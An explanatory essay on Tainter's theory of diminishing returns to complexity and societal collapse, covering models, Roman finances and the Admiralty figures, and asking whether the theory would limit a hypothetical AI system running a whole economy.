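# Diminishing returns to complexity, and whether they would limit a dominant AI system

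## What do complexity, diminishing returns and collapse mean here?

The theory of diminishing returns to complexity, developed in the 1980s by the American anthropologist and historian Joseph Tainter, is an explanation of why societies collapse. A society responds to its problems by adding officials, specialists, rules and layers of administration. The early additions bring large benefits for the resources they use, but later ones bring less. A society that keeps spending resources on them can become too weak to survive a shock it would once have absorbed.

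In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), Tainter sorted the existing explanations of collapse into eleven groups, including exhausted resources, invaders, class conflict and bad luck. He mostly criticized their logic, because scholars argued over whether there had been a drought but seldom asked how one could bring down a state. He thought the economic explanations were the soundest but too narrow, and set out to build one that would apply to foraging bands as well as to Rome. In a 2020 New York Times Magazine article, Ben Ehrenreich called the book the seminal text in the study of societal collapse.

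Some of the resources that Tainter says complexity requires go to people who plan, keep records, inspect and manage. Artificial intelligence might one day do this work with very few resources. Would an AI system that ran a whole economy then escape the diminishing returns that an emperor's staff faced, or would it meet them too? *How AI Is A Sign Of Collapse*, a post on the blog indi.ca, gives one quick answer, grouping AI with self-checkout tills and electric cars as added complication that makes civilisation more fragile. An equally quick guess is that AI would remove the limit because its thinking would require so few resources. Anyone who answers has to say which outcome they mean. Gains can slow down while each addition still helps, or they can stop altogether, which is stagnation. Collapse means that the society loses much of its organisation within a few decades.

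### Complexity

Tainter uses "complexity" to mean something closer to a count than to difficulty of understanding. In his 1988 book, a society's complexity covers its size, the number of different parts, the variety of specialised roles, and the arrangements that make these work as a whole. He cites figures showing that a hunter-gatherer society has no more than a few dozen distinct kinds of social position, while modern European censuses list 10,000 to 20,000 occupations.

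*Social complexity and sustainability* (Tainter, 2006) gives a shorter definition of complexity, as differentiation in structure and behaviour together with the degree of organisation or constraint. It leaves out size, which makes it better suited to the question about AI. Complexity here means the number of different parts, roles, rules and levels of control in a society or organisation, and how highly organised they are. A thousand clerks who all copy the same form make an office bigger but not much more complex. Dividing them into forty kinds of clerk, with supervisors, a rulebook and an appeals desk, makes the office more complex without increasing the headcount. Likewise, a thousand copies of one AI program add little complexity unless they are organised into different roles.

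Tainter uses "complexity" as a neutral term. He mostly avoids "civilisation" because he thinks it implies that societies like our own are superior. He treats complexity as a continuous scale, with no threshold at which a society becomes complex. He also stresses that highly complex societies are unusual, citing Robert Carneiro's estimate that small, self-governing communities account for 99.8 percent of human history.

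In the 2006 article, Tainter wrote that complexity is not inherently detrimental, and that people resort to it because it works most of the time. He counts the longer and healthier lives of the past two centuries among its benefits.

### Collapse

Tainter says a society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". "Established" means the society had been at that level, or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations. "Rapid" means the loss took no more than a few decades. "Significant" means the society lost a substantial part of its political structure. After a collapse, there are fewer ranks and occupations, central control is weaker, there is less trade, less information passes between capital and provinces, and each government rules a smaller territory.

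Many famous societies therefore ended without collapsing. Tainter calls the Carolingian Empire, built by Charlemagne's dynasty in western Europe, an unsuccessful attempt at empire-building, because it never held its level of complexity long enough for the loss to count as a collapse. He classes milder or slower losses as weakness and decline. The Byzantine and Ottoman empires both ended, but neither collapsed by his definition.

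Where to draw the line is a matter of judgement, though. His own survey of Mesopotamian collapses includes the empire of Hammurabi, which lasted only about eighty years, from roughly 1792 BC to the death of Hammurabi's son around 1712 BC. A stricter reader could exclude it for the same reason as the Carolingian empire.

Mass death can accompany a collapse but is not part of the definition. Estimates of the population loss in Greece after the Mycenaean palaces fell, around 1200 BC, range from 75 to 90 percent. Art and learning may even flourish after a collapse. Chinese political unity effectively ended when northerners sacked the capital of the Western Zhou dynasty in 771 BC, and the centuries of war that followed produced Confucius and most of classical Chinese political thought. Small societies can collapse too, as when a region under one chief breaks up into feuding villages or settled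 gardeners go back to foraging.

A society that collapses often breaks up into the units from which it was assembled. An empire made of former kingdoms, for example, can split back into those kingdoms. Tainter borrows a term for this from Herbert Simon, who called a system "nearly decomposable" when its components could survive on their own.

### The four propositions

Tainter rests his explanation on four claims:

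1. Human societies are problem-solving organisations.
2. Social and political systems need energy to maintain them.
3. Greater complexity brings greater costs per head.
4. Investment in complexity, as a way of solving problems, often reaches a point of declining marginal returns.

He regards the first three as groundwork for the fourth, which is the one that does the explaining.

Tainter's description of societies as problem-solving organisations sounds rosier than he intends. Anthropologists have long disagreed about whether states arose to meet shared needs, such as defence or irrigation, or to protect a ruling class from everyone else. Tainter leans towards shared needs, but he points out that the state is a response to some problem on either view. He also grants that elites have probably taken more than their services were worth more often than they have taken less. This matters when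 adding up the benefits of complexity, because a new corps of tax collectors may be an excellent investment for the court and a pure loss for the village.

Tainter's propositions about energy and cost are linked, because a society spends more of its energy on upkeep as it grows more complex. A kingdom, unlike a foraging band, has to feed scribes, soldiers and their supervisors, none of whom grow food. The anthropologist Leslie White, on whom Tainter draws, estimated that a society running mainly on human muscle has about a twentieth of a horsepower per person, against hundreds or thousands in an industrial society. In 1988 Tainter called the rising cost per head an immutable fact, whatever the source of energy. In 2006 he described the cost of complexity as the energy, labour, money or time needed to create, maintain and replace a complex system, and said that before fossil fuels this meant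 people worked harder. Cheap machine thinking would affect the proposition about rising cost more directly than the other three.

In economics, the average return is total output divided by total input, and the marginal return is the extra output from one more unit of input. Returns diminish when each extra unit of input adds less output than the one before, though total output may still be rising.

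American dairy farming between 1850 and 1910 shows the difference between average and marginal returns. According to figures Tainter takes from Fred Bateman, a cow in 1850 gave 2,371 pounds of milk a year for about 77 hours of work. By 1910 farmers were milking through the winter, feeding better and cleaning more, and a cow gave 3,570 pounds for about 141 hours. Total output per cow rose by half, but the average return fell from 30.8 pounds an hour to 25.4. The marginal return was lower still, at about 19 pounds an hour, because the extra 1,199 pounds took nearly 64 more hours. Some of those hours went into meeting stricter sanitary rules, however, and measuring output in pounds doesn't count the benefit of cleaner milk. The returns to a court system or a ministry are hard to measure for much the same reason.

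Tainter argues that returns fall because people reasonably start with general solutions that take few resources. Once they have used those up, the remaining problems need more specialised solutions that take more resources. He admits that this is not exactly the process economists mean by a law of diminishing returns in manufacturing. The proposition includes the word "often" because it is a claim about a frequent pattern in history, which evidence could count against.

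### Diminishing, negative and net returns

Suppose a society adds five layers of administration, one at a time, and each layer costs 20 units a year to run. The numbers are invented.

| Layers | Total benefit | Benefit added by the last layer | Total cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | 160 | 60 | 40 | 120 |
| 3 | 190 | 30 | 60 | 130 |
| 4 | 200 | 10 | 80 | 120 |
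| 5 | 195 | −5 | 100 | 95 |

Returns diminish from the second layer onwards, since the second adds 60 and the first adds 100. A further layer is still worth adding as long as its benefit exceeds its cost of 20. The second layer leaves the society 40 better off and the third leaves it another 10 better off, so three layers are best here. If B(n) is the total benefit of n layers, the net benefit is B(n) − 20n, which peaks at 130 when n = 3.

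The fourth layer costs 20 but raises total benefits by only 10, from 190 to 200. A society can still mistake it for a worthwhile layer, because it does some good and its staff could truthfully list their achievements. Returns become negative only with the fifth layer, which reduces total benefits even before its cost is counted, perhaps because its officials get in the way of the other four.

The table shows net benefit rising more slowly, peaking, and then falling as the society keeps adding administration. Even with all five layers, the net benefit is 95, which is more than the society had with one. The table does not show a collapse. A rapid loss of complexity takes further steps, involving shocks that the society no longer has the resources to handle and members who would rather leave.

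Popular accounts tend to skip the distinction. The introduction to Urgent Futures' *When, How, & Why Complex Societies Collapse*, a podcast interview with Tainter from February 2026, describes diminishing returns as a process that continues until the cost of maintaining the system outweighs its benefits. In the table, returns diminish almost from the start, but the cost never outweighs the benefits.

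Tainter has not always kept the two apart. His best-known drawing plots the benefits of complexity against its level, as a curve that rises, flattens and then falls. In 1988 he described a point far down the falling side as one where benefits had dropped back to what the society once enjoyed at a lower level of complexity. In a 2006 caption for the same drawing, he wrote that costs exceed benefits at that point. These are different claims, and the drawing can support only the first, because it has no line for costs.

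The table simplifies by assuming that every layer takes the same amount of resources, while Tainter expects later layers to take more. If layers took fewer resources, the best stopping point could change. The table also doesn't show what the benefit is measured against. Tainter notes that societies usually spend the extra resources just to keep things as they are, so a layer can be worth adding even if nothing visibly improves, because its benefit is the harm it prevents.

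### A dominant AI system

A dominant AI system is a hypothetical AI system, or a set of copies acting as one, that runs a whole economy and has no rival of comparable power. The nearest established concept is the singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could be a singleton. It could also contain a great variety of independent agents pursuing their own aims.

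A dominant AI system does more than a singleton has to. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that enforces only a few background conditions, such as public security, and goes almost unnoticed in daily life. It would have supreme power but very little to administer. A system that runs an economy has to decide what mines, farms and hospitals do and coordinate their work, and complexity in Tainter's sense would accumulate in those tasks.

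Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton must be as rigid and inefficient as large human bureaucracies. He also accepts that additional layers of bureaucracy would substantially burden some kinds of singleton, and says that the size of the burden depends on their structure and technology. He thinks a singleton of some kind will more likely than not form eventually, but he includes world governments as well as machines, so this is not a forecast that an AI will run the economy.

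The hope that AI could escape diminishing returns rests on cheap cognition, meaning planning, analysis and supervision that AI does at a small fraction of the cost of human work. Cheap cognition does not by itself lower the price of steel or electricity. It also does not by itself remove coordination cost, which is the time and energy spent on making many parts work together and the errors made in doing so, because two departments can still misunderstand each other even if each does its own thinking cheaply.

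Tainter built his theory on human societies and tested it in detail on three of them: the Western Roman Empire, the Classic Maya and the Chacoans of the American Southwest. No dominant AI system exists to test it on. Organisation needs energy whether people or machines do it, but several steps in the theory depend on human motives, such as peasants tiring of taxes and provinces seeing an advantage in going their own way. The historical cases cannot settle whether growing complexity must take more resources and bring smaller returns when the administrators are copies of one program, because all the administrators in those cases were human. People living under such a system could still resent the burden, even if the copies never did.

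## How do falling returns lead a society to collapse?

In the invented example of five layers of administration, the society ended up poorer than it could have been, but it did not collapse. To explain collapse, Tainter has to show why a society keeps adding layers that use more resources than they bring in, why it keeps the old ones, and how poor returns can lead to a rapid loss of organisation.

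### Cheap solutions come first

People tend to use their best options first. Foragers start with the richest and most easily collected food, and the English turned to coal only when wood ran short. Inventions follow the same pattern. According to figures Tainter cites, doubling the efficiency of a steam engine in the twentieth century would have saved much less fuel than a 10 percent improvement in the eighteenth, because early engines wasted so much. In government, part-time leaders come before full-time ones, and generalists come before specialists.

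In his plainest example, a farming population feeds itself about 2,000 calories per person per day without any officials. Then the soil deteriorates or the population grows, and harvests fall. The society appoints people to organise irrigation and storage, and the supply returns to 2,000 calories. People eat as much as before, but now they must also support the organisers.

Tainter counts this as a fall in the return, since the same amount of food now takes more resources to produce. The organisers may still have been well worth supporting because of the hunger they prevented, but the society has less to spare than it had before the soil failed.

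Arms races have a similar effect. If two rival kingdoms both double their armies, both pay more and neither is any safer.

### Why the additions stay

Societies rarely undo the complexity they have added. Taxes go up more often than down, armies seldom shrink, and each new monument needs upkeep. Societies respond to new problems by building on what they already have, so Tainter expects complexity to grow exponentially, with each increase a fraction of an already inflated total.

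His best-known illustration is the staff of the British Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy.

| Year | Ships | Officers and men | Dockyard workers | Dockyard officials and clerks | Admiralty officials and clerks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 542 | 125,000 | 57,000 | 3,249 | 4,366 |
| 1928 | 317 | 90,700 | 62,439 | 4,558 | 7,729 |
| 1938 | 308 | 89,500 | 39,022 | 4,423 | 11,270 |
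| 1948 | 413 | 134,400 | 48,252 | 6,120 | 31,636 |
| 1958 | 238 | 94,900 | 40,164 | 6,219 | 32,237 |
| 1964 | 182 | 84,900 | 41,563 | 7,395 | 32,035 |
| 1967 | 114 | 83,900 | 37,798 | 8,013 | 33,574 |

The Admiralty had one official for every 29 people in the navy in 1914, and one for every two and a half by 1967.

In the table, Tainter says dockyard officials increased by 247 percent and Admiralty officials by 769 percent, but those are the 1967 figures as percentages of the 1914 ones. The actual increases are 147 and 669 percent. He also labels the first column "capital ships", which means battleships and other ships of the largest class, but Britain never had 542 of those. Hansard (1926), the record of British parliamentary debates, gives a total of 545 ships on the navy's effective list in March 1914. Redwood (2026), in *Many more Admirals than ships*, repeats a count of 62 capital ships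 in 1914 and 20 in 1928.

The figures come from the British historian C. Northcote Parkinson, who mocked the Admiralty in an essay for The Economist. Parkinson (1955) counted 2,000 Admiralty officials in 1914 and 3,569 in 1928. A minister's answer in Hansard (1926) gives similar figures, with 2,072 headquarters staff before the First World War and 3,289 in January 1926. Tainter's column lists about twice as many people, so it must cover a wider group. Growth between 1914 and 1928 is almost the same in both, at 78 percent for Parkinson and 77 percent for Tainter.

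Parkinson thought administrations grow because officials want subordinates and "make work for each other". In his story, an overworked official asks for two assistants, each of whom later asks for two more. Soon seven people are redrafting the letter that one person used to write, and the original official is busier than ever. Tainter thinks this is too simple. He cites figures showing that administrators also multiplied relative to production workers in private firms in five countries, even though firms have to make a profit. He attributes the growth to coordination, because an organisation with more parts has more information to process and more work in fitting the parts together.

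The table shows that the Admiralty's staff nearly tripled between 1938 and 1948, a decade that included the Second World War. Over the next nineteen years it grew by only 6 percent, while the number of ships fell by almost three quarters. Parkinson's essay had predicted growth of more than 5 percent a year whatever the workload. The dates suggest instead that the Admiralty added 20,000 officials in an emergency and kept them in peacetime. The table is therefore better evidence that added staff stay than that staff numbers grow by themselves. It is weak evidence about returns, because a ship of 1967 could do things no ship of 1914 could, so a count of ships doesn't measure what the navy could do.

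### Complexity makes work of its own

A complex society uses part of its resources to deal with problems that its own complexity has caused. Tainter takes one example from the economist Mancur Olson. A government issues a regulation or a tax, and lobbyists look for loopholes. Regulators close the loopholes, which makes the rules longer and gives the lobbyists more text to search. Both sides hire more specialists, and the process has no natural end.

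Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, gives another example. More complex links between the parts of a technological system create more ways for a catastrophic accident to happen, even if each part is as reliable as before. The society then has to spend more on preventing accidents. Unlike Olson's spiral, these accidents can happen without anyone wanting to get around the rules, because they require only parts that affect one another.

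Rulers also have to pay for loyalty. In imperial Rome, a new emperor gave the soldiers a bounty and provided food and entertainment for the city crowds. People came to regard these gifts as a right, and the next emperor had to spend more just to avoid a revolt. A ruler who cuts the gifts has to spend more on control instead. Tainter suspects that the returns to coercion fall too, but he admits that there are few figures. He gives one example from the United States, where total crime rose by 258 percent between 1960 and 1973 while spending on law enforcement rose by 332 percent. We can't tell from these figures how much crime there would have been with fewer police.

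These costs increase one another. A larger administration needs more food, so farmers have to produce more. New canals and granaries need soldiers to guard them, and those soldiers also need food. As taxes rise to pay for all this, the government spends more to keep taxpayers loyal or afraid.

### Along the curve

On his curve of rising and falling benefits, Tainter marks three levels of complexity, C1, C2 and C3.

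Up to C1, investment in complexity brings high returns. Beyond C1, benefits still rise, but each addition brings less. Tainter expects discontent at this stage. Taxes and inflation rise, people argue about whether growth should continue, and new religions and ways of life spread. An industrial society may spend more on research, hoping to find a way out, and on education, as individuals compete for the best places in a weakening economy.

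Total benefits peak at C2. In the five-layer example, they peaked at the fourth layer, but the best place to stop was the third, so a society that keeps adding complexity until benefits peak has added too much. Beyond C2, more complexity reduces total benefits because taxes now damage the economy they are drawn from. Rulers may impose rigid controls to try to increase efficiency, as later Roman emperors did.

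At C3, benefits have fallen back to their level at C1, but the society is supporting a far larger apparatus. Tainter thinks a society at this point is likely to disintegrate rapidly.

Tainter argues that the danger of collapse begins at C1 and grows from there, but he doesn't mark a point where collapse must happen. This makes the theory hard to refute, because it fits both a society that fell soon after C1 and one that lasted until C3. He admits that no collapsed ancient society left the records needed to place it on the curve. Symptoms such as new religions and rising taxes aren't much help either, since they also appear in societies that are doing well.

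Tainter argues that societies don't stop at the best point on the curve because new problems keep arising. Foragers can respond to a shortage by spreading out, and so can farmers as long as there is empty land. A dense population has nowhere to go, so it has to respond by organising further, which moves it further along the curve each time.

I𝗍 is the weakest step in his argument.

The argument that falling returns lead to collapse assumes that a new problem always requires more organisation, but a society could sometimes handle it by reassigning its existing officials.

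### Two routes to collapse

Every large society has a failed harvest or a border raid somewhere, and it can plan for these. To survive a rarer, much bigger shock, such as a long drought or a major invasion, it needs a reserve of spare capacity or stored surplus. Tainter argues that falling returns use up this reserve. As running costs rise faster than benefits, the government spends its savings on ordinary expenses, unless it finds a new source of energy or wealth. It then has to pay for its response to the next big shock out of its current budget. Even if the society survives, it is weaker when another shock arrives.

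Suppose, for illustration, that a full reserve lets a society survive every shock except one so large that it has a 1 in 500 chance of arriving in any year. The chance of meeting such a shock within a century is about 18 percent. If the society uses up its reserve, a smaller shock with a yearly chance of 1 in 50 may be enough to bring it down, and the chance over a century rises to about 87 percent, even though the climate and the neighbours are no worse than before. Tainter says that collapse then needs little more than the passage of time.

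The other route to collapse begins when parts of the society want to leave. People in a province pay higher taxes while roads and irrigation canals decay and the frontier goes undefended, until they would do better on their own. Nobles and merchants may try to break away, and peasants may revolt or simply stop caring whether the state survives. He says that overtaxed peasants in the later Roman and Byzantine empires put up little resistance to the invaders who toppled them.

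When some provinces leave a society, the rest can have more reason to leave too. Suppose ten provinces share a central cost of 100, so that each pays 10, and each gets benefits worth 12. All of them gain by staying. If two leave and the central cost stays the same, the other eight have to pay 12.5 each, and all of them would be better off leaving. This helps to explain how a slow decline in returns could end in a fast collapse. It happens only if the central cost doesn't shrink with the territory, so it matters a lot whether added complexity stays in place.

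The two routes reinforce each other, because a government with no reserve cannot repair the roads or pay the soldiers who might hold a province. The society is then left with whatever level of organisation local resources can support.

### A model society of 400

Theories of collapse have not converged. *Global history, the emergence of chaos and inducing sustainability* attributes this partly to the theories having been mostly qualitative. Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021) turned Tainter's theory into a simulation in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*.

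Their society has 400 members, or nodes, each standing for something like a family line. All of them start as labourers, and random links connect them. An administrator produces nothing, but makes every labourer with a direct link to them more productive. The model calls these labourers coordinated. Total output in each step is

E = R(L + C^φ)

where L is the number of uncoordinated labourers and C the number of coordinated ones. The exponent φ is a little above 1 and sets how much coordination helps. R is a random number that stands for luck. It is usually close to 1 and occasionally much lower. Whenever output per head falls below 1, the society appoints one more administrator, choosing the coordinated labourer with the most links. In the basic version nobody ever goes back to labouring.

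The first administrators raise the society's total output. If any two members have a 5 percent chance of a link, an administrator has about 20 links on average. With φ at 1.05, coordinating 20 labourers raises their output from 20 units to about 23, and the society loses only the one unit that the administrator used to produce. Later administrators add less, because their links are mostly to people who are already coordinated, and a second administrator doesn't raise a labourer's output. Schunck and colleagues calculate that the best number of administrators at these settings is about 34, which gives an output of about 1.15 units per head.

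If we set R to 1 and assume that every labourer is coordinated, output per head after that is (400 − A)^φ / 400, where A is the number of administrators.

| Administrators | Labourers | Output per head, φ = 1.05 | Output per head, φ = 1.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 350 | 1.17 | 2.51 |
| 100 | 300 | 1.00 (just under) | 2.09 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| 240 | 160 | 0.52 | 1.00 (just under) |
| 300 | 100 | 0.31 | 0.57 |

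The society can meet its needs with up to about 99 administrators when φ = 1.05, and up to about 240, more than half its members, when φ = 1.18.

The society also appoints administrators more slowly when they are more effective. In this model, the probability that R falls below r is r^15. With 50 administrators and φ = 1.05, the society falls short whenever R is below about 0.85, which happens roughly once in 11 steps. With φ = 1.18, it falls short only when R is below about 0.4, which happens about once in a million steps.

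Once the society passes its limit, it faces a shortage even with perfect luck. It responds by appointing an administrator at every step, and each appointment makes the next shortage worse. This is the reason Tainter gives for a society's decline. At φ = 1.05, the last 300 labourers disappear in about 300 steps of a simulation that can run for 10,000.

Schunck and colleagues also tried a version in which people switch at random between administrator and labourer. Collapse becomes very unlikely if each member has at least a 1 in N chance of switching per step, where N is the number of members. This is because the society appoints at most one administrator per step, and when nearly all of 400 members are administrators, a 1 in 400 chance returns about one of them to labour per step.

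A society that survives in this sense can still produce far less than it needs. In an example with a switching chance of 2 percent, slightly more than half the members end up as administrators, and output settles at about 0.5 per head, half of what the society needs. With a chance of 0.275 percent, just above the threshold, the model's equations imply about 382 administrators supported by 18 labourers, at roughly a twentieth of the necessary output. The society still survives because the model's population is fixed, so nobody can starve, and collapse means zero output.

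The journal version, *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* (Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues, 2024), is franker about the model's limits. Its authors concede that without role changes collapse is "hardwired into the system", because the society adds administrators automatically and loses them only by chance. No one dismisses administrators when there are too many. Schunck and colleagues defend this assumption by citing Tainter's finding that societies seldom solve problems by cutting complexity. But Tainter also lists deliberate simplification as one of three long-term outcomes, so his finding doesn't justify ruling it out.

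They also changed the formula to E = R(L^a + cC^b), with a and b both at 0.75, so that each extra labourer adds less than the one before. Here c measures how much coordination helps. With c at its standard value of 1.05, the same calculation gives a limit of about 25 administrators instead of 99, so the particular numbers mean little. Any version will have some limit if each added administrator means one fewer worker, but the result would change if an administrator took almost nothing from the workforce.

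The model is also less about complexity than its title suggests. All its administrators do the same job at the same level, so the administration grows without becoming more complex in Tainter's sense. Schunck and colleagues acknowledge that the model represents only one feature of complexity.

### A model in which resources run out

*Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (Bardi, Falsini and Perissi, 2018) derives a curve like Tainter's from a different cause. Its simplest model has two stocks, natural resources and "the economy", which covers everything people build from those resources. Production is proportional to the two stocks multiplied together, and the economy wears out at a constant rate. The economy can therefore grow only while resources are above a certain level, and below that level it shrinks, however well people run it. If the resources don't renew themselves, production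 rises and falls in a symmetrical bell shape.

A larger version adds pollution and a stock called "bureaucracy", which includes the army, the court and the priests. Bureaucracy takes capital from the economy but also helps production a little. Collapse is more abrupt in this version because the economy loses capital to the bureaucracy while its supply of resources is shrinking. Depending on the settings, either the bureaucracy or the economy can disappear first.

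Bardi and colleagues then plotted production against the size of the bureaucracy. Production rises and later falls, as in Tainter's drawing. The bureaucracy eventually shrinks too, but production doesn't recover. A society that cuts its bureaucracy back to an earlier size produces less than it did before at that size, because it has used up the resources in between.

The two models disagree about whether cutting administration would restore output. In the model of Schunck and colleagues, output depends only on how many people are working now and how many of them have an administrator, so sending surplus administrators back to work would restore it immediately. In the model of Bardi and colleagues, the same reform comes too late because the society has already used up its natural resources. Administrators who required no labor or resources would rescue the society of 400 in the first model,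 but they would not replace the resources lost in the second.

Bardi and colleagues say that their results support Tainter's hypothesis, but it is hard to see why, since their two-stock model produces a curve like his without including any bureaucracy. The journal version, *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (Bardi, Falsini and Perissi, 2019), measures complexity by the size of the economy instead. Their historical plots have the same problem. One plots the Roman state's income against the size of its army. Another, with a similar shape, plots American sperm oil production against the tonnage of the whaling fleet between 1820 and 1880. Whaling declined because the whalers had killed too many whales. If depletion alone can produce the curve, finding it in historical data doesn't show that complexity caused the decline.

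Other models produce collapse without either mechanism. *Self-organized Collapse of Societies* (2025) includes no ranks or officials, and produces a variety of collapses from the interaction between economic growth and social reactions. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) describes a society and its natural resources with a small set of equations, and finds that collapse is often unavoidable when nature's ability to regenerate is permanently damaged. A simulation can show that Tainter's account is coherent, but several other accounts are equally coherent, so only historical evidence can show which one describes what happened.

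### Fitting a curve to fourteen empires

Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, went to the historical data. They describe an empire's territory x, as a share of its maximum, with the equation

dx/dt = r x (1 − e^(αt))

where t is the number of years since the empire's peak and is negative before it. The number r sets the speed of expansion. The term e^(αt) stands for a burden of administration and coordination that grows exponentially at the rate α. Before the peak the bracket is positive and the empire grows, and afterwards it is negative and the empire shrinks. They fitted the resulting curve to fourteen empires, from the Mongols to Napoleonic France, and report a good match for all of them.

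However, with any positive α, the equation makes every empire decline, and the burden keeps growing at the same rate even while the territory shrinks. A smooth curve with three adjustable numbers will also fit most things that rise and fall once. Showing that the burden is administrative therefore takes separate evidence, which Roman and colleagues offer for only a few cases. Britain's overseas Colonial Service grew from about 1,000 officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, or roughly 5 to 7 percent a year, which is close to the fitted rate of 7 percent. In Qing China, state spending grew at about the fitted rate of 2 percent, but mainly because the government was fighting large rebellions, so the unrest may have caused the cost. For Nazi Germany, they use the square root of GDP, which measures output rather than administration.

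They also removed some abrupt changes from the data before fitting, judging that these probably reflected how people had recorded the territory. The removed changes included the Mongol Empire's fall from 24 million to 11 million square kilometres between 1309 and 1310, and the Portuguese Empire's loss of 90 percent of its area between 1820 and 1822. At least the Portuguese loss was real, because Brazil, a large part of the empire, decided to leave and declared its independence in 1822.

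## Did Rome and other states really decline this way?

Territory alone cannot show whether an empire was getting less for what it spent. For Rome, Tainter also looked at what conquest brought in, what the army cost and how much silver the emperors put in their coins. Rome is the only one of his three main cases with written accounts of taxes and pay.

### Conquest that paid for itself

For about two centuries, Roman conquest more than covered its costs. In 167 BC the Romans seized the treasury of Macedonia and stopped taxing themselves. In 130 BC they annexed Pergamon, in what is now western Turkey, and the state budget rose from 100 million to 200 million sesterces a year. Pompey's conquest of Syria in 63 BC raised it to 340 million. Julius Caesar then took so much gold from Gaul that the metal lost 36 percent of its value. Tainter calls this kind of windfall an energy subsidy because it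 let Rome spend what other people's land and labour had produced.

Tainter gives three reasons why Rome's gains from conquest had to end. Rome ran out of rich neighbours that it could beat, which left Persia, which was too strong, and the German tribes, who were too poor. Provinces far from the sea took more resources to govern. Rome could also take a province's treasure only once, but had to garrison the province every year. If a conquest brings in 100 units of treasure, and the province then pays 8 a year in taxes and costs 10 a year to hold, the profit is gone after fifty years. Rome held some provinces for more than four hundred years. According to Tainter, Spain and Macedonia cost more to administer than they paid.

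Augustus, the first emperor, stopped large-scale expansion, and Tainter thinks the return on empire had already fallen a long way by then. But judging by his own figures, the state's finances improved over the next century. Revenue rose from about 500 million sesterces a year in the middle of Augustus's reign to between 1.2 and 1.5 billion under Vespasian (69–79). Over the same period the number of legions rose only from 25 to 30, and a legionary's pay stayed at 225 denarii a year. Tainter prints the revenue figures as thousands instead of millions in one passage, but this must be a slip, because he gives 500 million for Augustus elsewhere.

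Some emperors also cut back. Hadrian (117–138) gave up his predecessor's conquests in Mesopotamia. Antoninus Pius (138–161) tried to reduce the number of officials and left a surplus of 675 million denarii, or 2.7 billion sesterces. That was about two years of revenue at the level under Vespasian.

His successor, Marcus Aurelius, spent the reserve. A plague broke out in 165 or 166 and lasted about fifteen years, killing between a quarter and a third of the people in some areas, and wars with Germanic tribes took up much of his reign. He raised new taxes and auctioned the palace valuables. It took these two rare shocks at once to empty the reserve, whereas Tainter's theory would suggest that running costs had already used it up. Tainter's better point is that few other emperors managed to save anything for emergencies.

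### Less silver in the coins

Tainter's clearest sign of strain is the denarius, the silver coin that paid the soldiers.

| Emperor | Silver in the denarius | Legionary's yearly pay | Silver in the pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nero (54–68) | 91.8% | 225 denarii | 207 |
| Domitian (81–96) | 90.8% | 300 denarii | 272 |
| Antoninus Pius (138–161) | 80.0% | 300 denarii | 240 |
| Marcus Aurelius (161–180) | 76.2% | 300 denarii | 229 |
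| Septimius Severus (193–211) | 58.3% | 400 denarii | 233 |

The first two columns of figures are Tainter's, and he mentions no change in pay between Domitian and Septimius Severus. The last column multiplies them, assuming the coins always weighed the same. A soldier under Septimius Severus received a third more coins than one under Domitian, but about 14 percent less silver. In his text, Tainter gives an even lower silver content under Septimius Severus, 43 to 56 percent. Debasement let the emperors pay soldiers more coins without giving them more silver. It is good evidence that the emperors were short of silver, but it doesn't show that each soldier took more silver to maintain. Emperors also debased the coins outside emergencies. The silver content fell from 84 to 80 percent under Antoninus Pius, while he was saving money.

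Ugo Bardi, one of the modellers who derived a curve like Tainter's from shrinking resources, has a simpler explanation for the shortage. He argues that Rome had exhausted its best gold and silver mines, especially those in Spain. One of Tainter's figures fits this quite well. In the 150 years before 301, the price of gold rose 45-fold and that of silver 86-fold, so silver became almost twice as expensive relative to gold. If Bardi is right, the coins mostly reflect the output of the mines. Digging deeper for poorer ore brings diminishing returns to mining, but these have little to do with the number of officials.

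Prices rose slowly at first. A modius of wheat, about nine litres, cost half a denarius in the second century, and in 301 the emperor Diocletian fixed its price at 100, an average increase of less than 4 percent a year over 150 years. Prices then rose much faster. The solidus, a new gold coin, was worth 4,250 denarii in 324 and 250,000 in 337, an increase of about 37 percent a year. But this inflation was largely over by the fifth century, before the western empire fell, and the solidus kept its value for seven hundred years.

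### A larger army and more officials

Between 235 and 284 the empire nearly broke up. It had at least 27 recognised emperors in those 49 years, and at least twice as many usurpers died trying to take the throne. Invaders and Roman armies stripped the countryside, plague returned, and the government abandoned several frontier provinces. It began collecting taxes in supplies or bullion so that it would not have to accept its own coins.

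Diocletian (284–305) and Constantine (306–337) restored order with a much bigger state. The army numbered just over 300,000 before 235. It reached 400,000 by 284, between 500,000 and 600,000 under these two emperors, and 650,000 by the end of the fourth century. Diocletian divided the provinces into many smaller ones and shared power among four rulers, each with his own court and a similar staff. The government separated civil from military posts, and mobile troops from frontier garrisons. To keep essential work going, it made many occupations hereditary and tied tenant farmers to the land.

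All this made the empire more complex, but most of the money was not spent on complexity. Tainter says the new civil administration cost about as much as two or three extra legions, and that the larger army cost far more. The army had also added cavalry, and feeding a horse cost as much as feeding a soldier. By the fifth century the civil service had just over 30,000 people, or about one for every twenty soldiers. The British Admiralty alone had more officials and clerks in 1967 (33,574). Doubling the size of an army without adding new ranks or kinds of unit doesn't make it more complex, so much of the later empire's burden was a cost of war rather than of complexity.

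Tainter argues that this spending brought no extra benefit because it only kept the empire where it was. The British historian Peter Heather, in *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005), stresses how much the threat had changed. The Sasanians, who took over Persia in the 220s, were a far more dangerous rival than the dynasty they replaced. If the benefit of an army is the harm it prevents, the reforms look much better, since the Western Empire lasted for nearly two centuries after Diocletian came to power.

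### Taxes and the countryside

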